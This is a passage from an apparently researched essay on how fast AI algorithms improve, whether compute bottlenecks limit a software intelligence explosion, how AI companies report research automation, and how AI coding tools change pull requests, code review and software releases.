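Part of the spread in estimates comes from distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Most estimates count only the small model's compute. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the large model's abilities and took 3% of the compute. Catch-up estimates that include such models will therefore be high, and they are a poor guide to how fast the best models improve. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that three well-known estimates each describe a different kind of progress, despite their similar halving times of six to eight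 months.

### Why the gains depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, far less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for other inventions brought the total to about 76.

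They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. In both designs, the error above an unavoidable minimum followed a simple law:

remaining error = k · C^(−a)

Here C is the training compute, k is a constant and a sets how fast the error falls. They found that a was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^0.39, so the transformer's advantage becomes about 2.4 times larger with each tenfold increase in its training compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

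If these lines are extended to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to the transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain. Dividing compute between parameters and text as Chinchilla did contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same work as 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. Over eleven years, those rates correspond to 100-fold and 22,000-fold gains, so the 2.5 seems to include gains that the revised paper does not explain.

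This is a long extrapolation, since the largest LSTM runs used roughly a hundred thousand times less compute than a big training run in 2023. If the gap between the two values of a were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured error at small scale held fixed. Ho and colleagues had looked for scale-dependent gains in their data and found them negligible. But Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI piece, now thinks that these gains and better data both play an important part, and that neither fully explains the numbers. He is probably right not to choose between them, since the evidence for dependence on scale is experimental but the experiment was very small.

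If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the number of new ideas. The transformer, a 2017 design, became more valuable each time companies bought more chips, and a standard measure counts that gain as algorithmic progress. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers of one modern type improves by about 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that a developer can measure a method with a constant advantage by testing it once at one size, but has to test a scale-dependent method at many sizes.

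### Did theory help?

None of the four advances followed from a theory that predicted it would work. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, complained in an award speech at the main machine-learning conference that the field had become alchemy. He said its methods often worked, but nobody could explain why they worked or failed. He described a model that broke when someone changed how a piece of software rounded numbers. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that engineers could build on.

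Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison to alchemy insulting and wrong. He replied that useful inventions often come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also said that demanding theory first had led researchers to neglect neural networks for years because they lacked theoretical guarantees, even though they worked. Rahimi and his co-author Benjamin Recht answered that alchemy had produced useful things, such as metalworking and dyes, along with a good deal of nonsense.

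LeCun was right about what produced AlexNet, and the transformer's record since 2017 supports him too. But Rahimi had a point when he criticised the standard explanation of batch normalization, a popular 2015 method for stabilising training, as vague. Within a year, experiments by other researchers had undermined that explanation, although the method still worked.

People found scaling laws by measurement, without first deriving them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares them to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which were also useful before anyone could explain them. The history of Kaplan's rule shows the risk of relying on an unexplained pattern, because people can't predict where it will stop holding.

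Theory has helped most clearly in choosing the settings for training. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far training moves the parameters at each step. Developers find a good value by trial and error, but a very large model is too expensive to train many times. A value that works on a small model often fails on a larger one. This happens because each signal inside a network is a sum over many parameters, so if they all shift by the same amount, the change in the sum grows with the width of the layer.

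Greg Yang and Edward Hu studied what happens as a neural network's width goes to infinity, and worked out how to rescale each layer's starting values and learning rate so that the changes during training stay about the same size at any width. The best settings for a small model are then also close to the best for a large one. In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the settings on one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed OpenAI's published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the search for settings used 7% as much compute as the full training run.

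Simon and colleagues expect more results like this and propose calling the subject learning mechanics. They argue mainly that deep learning is unusually easy to study, because researchers know the exact equations that govern training and can record every number inside the network, which physicists can rarely do. They cite simplified networks whose learning can be calculated exactly, limits such as infinite width, and patterns that recur in very different systems. They concede that theory still plays little part in everyday practice.

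Their case is weakest on data, because they accept that real collections of text and images have been hard to describe simply. Yet Patel and Han found that better data gave the larger gain in their experiments. Patel and Han also cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that AI systems could find many improvements in training data just by trial and error. If that works, trial and error could take much less effort before a theory of data exists.

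Theory could still make experiments more reliable by providing a way to calculate good training settings. Without one, a laboratory comparing two ideas may mistake better tuning for a better idea. Researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent was much worse than Adam, a newer method, for training transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap by choosing better settings. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might likewise shrink the advantage they measured for the transformer.

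## Researchers, computing power and experiments in AI development

Comparing two training methods fairly takes a lot of computing power, because a laboratory has to tune each one and test it on models of several sizes. Researchers may soon be easier to add than chips, because a company whose AI does research well could run thousands of copies at once but could not quickly get thousands of times as many chips. How much AI progress could speed up therefore depends on how well extra researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a fixed supply of computing power.

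AI companies use compute to train final models, to run experiments, and to run finished models (inference), including any that work as researchers. Using AI models as researchers therefore leaves fewer chips for experiments.

### A ceiling on extra labour

Some people expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without any new hardware. Tom Davidson sets out the main objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) before arguing against it. The objection is that machine learning researchers rarely know which methods will work until they try them, which takes compute. More researchers could plan experiments better and learn more from each one, but once the planning was as good as possible, extra researchers would have no compute to test their ideas. Ideas also get harder to find,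 so each advance would take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow down again.

The constant-elasticity formula quantifies this objection. Let x be research labour and y be compute, with equal weights and both equal to 1 today. If ρ is below 0 and labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed, the term x^ρ shrinks to zero, leaving (½)^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 this is 2^5, so research effort could never rise more than 32-fold, however many researchers a company added.

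| Labour multiplied by | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Without limit | no limit | 32 | 4 | 2 |

Equal weights are only an assumption. If a company divides its budget sensibly, each input's weight equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If research budgets are split the same way, compute has a weight of two thirds and the ceilings fall to about 7.6, 2.3 and 1.5.

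The value of ρ matters even more. Davidson quotes a post by Epoch AI researchers who said they knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used one from American manufacturing. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital there is about 0.7, which means a ρ of about −0.4 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about 6. The researchers concluded that any acceleration from software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson puts economists' estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which gives ceilings from just under 2 to about 100.

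### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from AI companies themselves. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy many more chips per researcher. A company that cannot will buy about the same number as before. Their equation is:

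ln(compute ÷ researchers) = constant + σ · ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A value this far above 1 would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

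In the second version, they divided research compute by the compute of a full training run, which gives the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its best models. They did this because models had grown so much that researchers learned less and less about the largest ones from an experiment of a given size. With this measure, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but zero is well within the margin of error and would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

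The two answers differ because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. For example, if the price of a unit of compute halves while the largest training runs become ten times as big, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Over these years, wages took up a shrinking share of the companies' budgets. If research depends on the number of units of compute, the companies were shifting their spending toward the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute could substitute for researchers. If it depends on large experiments instead, they were spending a larger share on an input that was getting more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

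Which of the two estimates is right depends on how large researchers' experiments need to be. Whitfill and Wu allow for learning from experiments below full scale, but this doesn't change their result as long as the saving in computing power stays constant. It would matter if researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments.

The data are too poor to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in every year, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

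The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 would make compute and researchers complements rather than substitutes. The second estimate stays near or below zero in all their checks, although every check shares the doubtful assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate.

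### Do researchers need large experiments?

Davidson gives a good reason to doubt that algorithmic progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest models. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer and fewer such experiments were possible. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

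A sceptic can answer that part of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs, since companies were scaling up throughout that period and Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with size. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capabilities equal training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. In that case, once algorithmic quality exceeds training compute, improving the algorithms further adds nothing. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their companies were scaling up. With a fixed number of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at that scale, though historical data cannot show what they would find.

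Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, supports the sceptics. The team reviewed past advances, ran some small tests, and found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply scale them up from smaller versions. However, development and validation may need very different amounts of compute. Google's researchers trained the original transformer on only eight GPUs, and the far larger runs that confirmed its value came later.

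Davidson's other arguments concern the borrowed estimates of ρ:

- Economists measured ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and forecasters are applying it to increases of a thousandfold or more.
- Their studies looked at having more workers, while AI researchers could also become smarter and faster.
- Estimates over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.
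- A company needs only one route to better AI that uses little compute. It could learn from smaller experiments, design better ones, or improve the software around a model without retraining it.

He also thinks the implied ceilings are implausibly low, because unlimited researchers could stop failing experiments early and make every part of the software faster, which has no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He thinks the choice between those values matters little until labour has grown more than a thousandfold, but the table's results for a thousandfold increase are 10 and 32. His estimate that the ceiling must be above 10 also rests largely on conversations with AI researchers, who have no experience of working with unlimited colleagues.

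He concludes that there is a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. He is unsure whether he really disagrees with Epoch AI.

### When would progress feed itself?

Even without a ceiling, progress can still slow down. Suppose AI can fully replace human researchers and the number of chips is fixed. More efficient algorithms then let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers look for still more efficient algorithms. Whether this loop speeds up depends on λ/β, the return to research, which compares the gain from extra effort with the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Whitfill and Wu's conditions, rewritten with β, are:

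| How researchers and compute combine | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Complements (σ below 1) | β below 0 |
| In between (σ = 1) | λ/β above 1 divided by the weight of labour |
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ/β above 1 |

The condition for complements is very demanding because it requires a β below 0, which means that every advance makes the next one easier. Progress would then accelerate even with a fixed human staff, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

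Davidson says returns are "comfortably good enough" for an explosion in the middle case, where ρ is 0 (σ = 1). With labour's weight at a third, an explosion would require λ/β above 3. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists published central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and a range of 1 to 4 from an earlier report that Davidson co-wrote. Only the part of that range above 3 would be enough.

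These conditions change if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train a model of the same ability with half the compute, and so run twice as many experiments at that level. Both inputs then double, and the only requirement is that λ/β exceed 1, whatever the value of σ. Davidson thinks this removes the basis of the objection, which assumes that one input stays fixed.

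Efficiency gains let a company run more experiments only if its researchers can keep experimenting at a fixed level of ability. If the company uses each gain to train a more capable model, its experiments must also be done at that higher level, and the two effects cancel. The company could instead keep the level the same for a while and build a very large, cheap workforce of AI researchers, though they would not necessarily be smarter.

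Some research also has to happen in order, because the result of one experiment determines what to try next. An equation in which progress simply rises with research effort leaves this out, so with enough AI researchers it predicts years of progress in five minutes, even though the researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. A report from July 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that such limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over research.

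### Asking for experiments

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of the four companies, think further modelling of the existing data will not help much. Their own estimates of λ/β for language models, image recognition and reinforcement learning are all above 1, but the margins of error are wide and include values below 1. When they accounted for compute taking about two thirds of research spending, all the estimates fell below 1.

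They criticize the data, including their own. Counting papers about language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the shortcut connections that the transformer borrowed from image recognition. Counting staff at AI companies leaves out academic research. Both omissions could bias the result by an unknown amount. The equation comes from studies of whole economies, whose research inputs grow by a few per cent a year.

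Ho and Whitfill propose several experiments. A company could give randomly chosen teams different compute budgets and compare what they discover. Researchers could also train models at many sizes to see how often a gain at small scale holds at a larger one, and test how much software progress comes from better data. However, testing an idea at the largest scale takes as much compute as the largest companies have, so few others could do it.

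Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper versions of the trial. One uses AI agents in place of the human staff. The other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both. If doubling either one adds little but doubling both adds a lot, the two are complements. The managers would be guessing, but they know more about their own teams than anyone who estimates σ from wages in job advertisements.

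### The feedback loop, step by step

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) tried to determine whether AI progress has already reached self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as the point at which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in people, compute or other outside inputs. AI already helps with research, but that alone does not meet the definition. Having AI do all the research might not meet it either, because progress could still slow down if ideas became harder to find quickly enough. The mathematician I. J. Good overlooked this possibility in 1965 when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion.

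Their loop has three links. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI from the same training compute. A more capable AI adds to research effort. More research effort then produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which the result rises when the cause rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if:

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithms > 1

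If the product is above 1, each pass through the loop produces a larger gain than the one before, and if it is below 1, the gains shrink toward zero.

The return to research is again λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1.

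They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling an algorithm's efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute, which gives the third factor a value of 6.5 on their scale. Work by Gundlach and colleagues casts doubt on this assumption, because the value of an algorithm seems to depend on the size of the model.

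They found almost no usable evidence on how strongly research effort responds to capabilities, so they calculated how strong the response would have to be for progress to accelerate. The other two factors multiply to 6.5, so the response has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. If research effort doubles, for example, algorithmic efficiency also doubles, and the next model gains about 4.5 points. At 15% a point, that gain roughly doubles research effort again, which is just enough to keep the pace constant.

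To compare this with experience, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them four times as productive. In early 2025, when coding agents came out, the productivity gain was close to zero. The index rose by 16 points between the early 2025 model and Claude Opus 4.8, so each point raised productivity by about 9% (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). This is below the 15% threshold.

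The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is an overestimate, and total research effort rises by less than the speedup in people's tasks because research also needs compute. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which give about 2% to 4% a point in the same calculation.

The threshold could also be too high. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency across all stages of training improves tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 rather than 1, and the threshold falls to about 7%. The same 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, so the answer depends on which of the two published estimates is used.

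Both percentages are also averages over a period in which AI went from almost no help to a lot. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. For now, their calculation is more useful for showing what companies would need to publish, above all how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how they divide their research budgets, and direct evidence of what AI contributes. Nobody outside the companies has figures for how much they spend on running AI for research.

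AI could also speed up AI research only briefly or only in some areas. If training a model took two steps that used equal amounts of compute, and AI could improve only one of them, total compute could fall by at most half. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models cheaper to run, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test.

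An AI could become excellent at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. However, AI companies can also add chips, because better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more compute. This feedback loop could help keep progress accelerating even if AI's improvements to algorithms are not enough to do so alone.

### More tasks and cheaper work

Standard models of research add up researchers' contributions, which assumes that enough weak researchers could replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

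Tadepalli therefore separates progress in AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from progress in its efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of a unit of compute on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve quickly.

For example, suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough compute to run AI that does the work of 900 more. Its research effort cannot exceed that of 1,000 researchers, even if AI learns to do every task, because the same chips must be spread across more tasks. Now suppose the company has unlimited AI, but the AI can do only half the tasks. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the 100 people doing the other half limit research effort to that of about 590 researchers.

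Efficiency has to double at least once for each doubling of total research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. That gives 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, just above the minimum.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still have to do. This gives a return on capability of 3.45, well above the required 1.

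Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of these inputs from the range of published estimates. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the combinations. Efficiency had the lower return in 80%, so he considers it the more likely bottleneck. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty.

Tadepalli points out that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out experimental compute, the main point of disagreement between Davidson and Epoch AI. Adding a limit on experiments could only lower the share. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, which could raise the share. The capability estimate seems optimistic, since it assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and that METR's software tasks are a good guide to AI research.

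### What the companies report

Outsiders cannot see how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies, so most of the direct evidence is self-reported. Anthropic sorted its model research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had taken over each one. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and Tadepalli notes that it published only the totals, so nobody else can check the ratings task by task.

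Under Tadepalli's formula, research effort would rise at most about 2.2-fold if AI did 26% of the tasks at no cost and people did the rest. This is only a rough illustration, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Claude also helps with the other 74%.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks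 as flat. If he is right, better benchmark scores have not yet made the models much better at the company's own research.

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. The increase suggests that OpenAI finds this use of compute worthwhile, but it does not measure the results of the work.

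These companies have a commercial reason to sound impressive, although Anthropic and OpenAI also have reasons to warn people about rapid progress. An outside measure of the result would be more reliable. As of September 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index had risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. The companies' use of AI grew enormously over the same period, along with their compute and staff. AI's help may have been too small to affect the trend, or it may have made up for ideas getting harder to find. The index cannot distinguish between these explanations.

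### Research taste

If AI takes over coding and running experiments, judgement may be the main human skill that remains scarce. AI researchers call this research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth asking, which ideas to test first, and when to give up on one. Someone with good taste predicts the results of experiments correctly more often than others.

Taste in choosing experiments is especially valuable when compute is fixed, because it is the most direct way for labour to replace compute, just as better designs can make up for slow testing in a drug laboratory. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than average. Their median guess was six times. The group is very small, but the result suggests that people in the field think better researchers help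 far more than additional average ones.

The evidence on whether AI has this judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared research decisions made by its staff and by Claude. Claude models from 2025 only matched the staff, but in April 2026 Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time. The comparison covers individual decisions, though, and good research also depends on making many good decisions in a row. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at this because they gave up sensible directions after weak tests.

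It is also unclear how an AI would learn research taste. A program can check a mathematical answer in seconds, which makes reinforcement learning easy, but a company may need months and a large training run to find out whether a research direction was good. Even the largest companies can do only a few such runs a year. If AI systems have to learn from those results, improving their judgement will depend on computing power for experiments. But they may be able to learn much of it instead from small experiments and records of past research, including failures that companies never published. In that case, the companies with the longest records would have an advantage that new competitors could not easily buy.

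## Writing, reviewing and adopting software

In a few years, AI has made code much easier to write, while the steps before and after coding have changed less. Software is therefore the closest thing to a real test of the weak-link argument. Long before these tools existed, engineers were arguing about how much it would help to make coding easier.

### Essential and accidental difficulty

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system for IBM in the 1960s, divided the difficulty of software into two kinds in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). Essential difficulty lies in working out what a program should do and how its parts fit together. Accidental difficulty comes from expressing that design in a programming language and getting it to run on a particular machine. In a program that calculates interest for a bank, deciding what happens when a customer closes an account in the middle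 of the month is an essential difficulty, while writing that rule without a syntax error is an accidental one.

Brooks thought the largest past gains had come from removing accidental difficulty. High-level languages, which spare programmers the details of the machine, had by most accounts made them at least five times as productive. But each gain leaves less accidental difficulty to remove. As with Amdahl's law, removing all of it can bring a tenfold gain only if it accounts for at least nine tenths of all effort, and Brooks doubted that so much was left. He predicted that no single development, AI included, would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

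Brooks's rule of thumb for scheduling a software project gave a third of the time to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing. If writing code took no time, a project would be only 1.2 times as fast. If testing took no time either, it would be three times as fast. Today's AI systems can also suggest designs and find mistakes in them, which no programming language does, so Brooks's limit applies to them only to the extent that people use them just to write code faster.

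### Why extra people delay a late project

Brooks is also known for the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Suppose three people plan to do 12 person-months of work in four months, but the first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. They have two months left to do nine person-months of work, so the manager hires two more people. One of the original three spends the third month training them. The other two do two person-months of work, which leaves seven for the last month, when five people can do only five. The team also has to divide up the work again and do more testing, so Brooks expected the project to finish about as late as if nobody had joined.

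Communication adds to the delay. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n−1)/2 links, so five people have 10 and fifty have 1,225. If each link takes half an hour of both people's time every week, each member of the small team spends 2 hours a week on coordination and each member of the large team spends 24.5. In a 40-hour week, the fifty people have a total of 775 hours left for the work itself, only about four times as many as the five. A team of forty would have more time left than the team of fifty, 820 hours. Real teams avoid some of this by limiting who has to talk to whom, but that takes planning too.

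An engineer with AI agents could in principle do the work of a team without most of these links. Whether this speeds up a whole company depends on what happens to the code afterwards.

### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it is merged into the shared code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's monthly output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the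 same.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase among the 564 developers with at least three active months. This raw figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. The main estimate of AI's own effect is a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adopting AI at only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant, although He and colleagues think both understate an effect that grows with use. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up over months.

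The company also tracked who checked the work:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed with comments | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that got written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number with written comments from a person therefore rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer apparently did about as much careful reviewing as before, and the company approved the rest without comment or left it to AI.

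So the company was able to merge more code only because it accepted less human review. Whether that was a loss depends on how much human reviewers had been catching. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that these measures miss security holes, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain, which might take years to show up.

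Reviewers also spent longer on each piece of AI-written work. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, but did not go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a larger analysis, of 278,790 review conversations, in which people did go through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with code by people. Both results suggest that AI-written code takes more of a reviewer's effort.

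*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the claim that AI review removes the problem of too many pull requests, although only 1% of developers had no experience of AI review. Large numbers of pull requests seemed to push developers towards AI review, but 89% of developers checked whether the AI's comments were valid, which also takes time.

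### From lines of code to finished programs

A pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, up to the programs they released. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared how the two developers' output changed over the next 30 weeks.

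They separated three generations of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. An interactive agent writes and edits code while the developer watches, and an autonomous agent works on a task alone and then submits a pull request. The table gives the rise in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
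|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up the separate effects, so it does not describe any one group of developers. It gives the headline result that coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% while releases rose by 30%. A release is a version of a program packaged for other people to use. Releases are counted regardless of size, so the 30% would understate the growth in released software if developers now put more into each one. It also covers only developers who had released something in the weeks before they adopted the tool.

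Demirer and colleagues fitted the constant-elasticity formula to the autocomplete results and found an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort at the next. This is close to the 0.3 that Charles Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. With the fitted values, even unlimited code would raise the number of files changed by at most 59%, and the limit shrinks at each later step, to about 9% for releases. Interactive agents have exceeded both limits because they also do some of the later work. The 0.25 estimate therefore applies to tools that only write code, and Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow as AI takes over more steps.

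They also looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025, though by different amounts in each store. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them, and MIT Sloan reports no rise in downloads or user reviews. A growing share of new apps never attract even a modest number of users. Either the extra apps are worse or people need time to find them, and the data fit both explanations. Software that companies write for their own use doesn't appear in app stores, so these figures exclude what may be a large part of the benefit.

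### METR's trials

Both studies had to account for developers choosing when to start using AI. A randomised trial avoids this problem, and METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. According to the blogger Philipp Dubach, the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster. The trial is still good evidence that people misjudge their own speed, but the tools it tested are now more than a year out of date.

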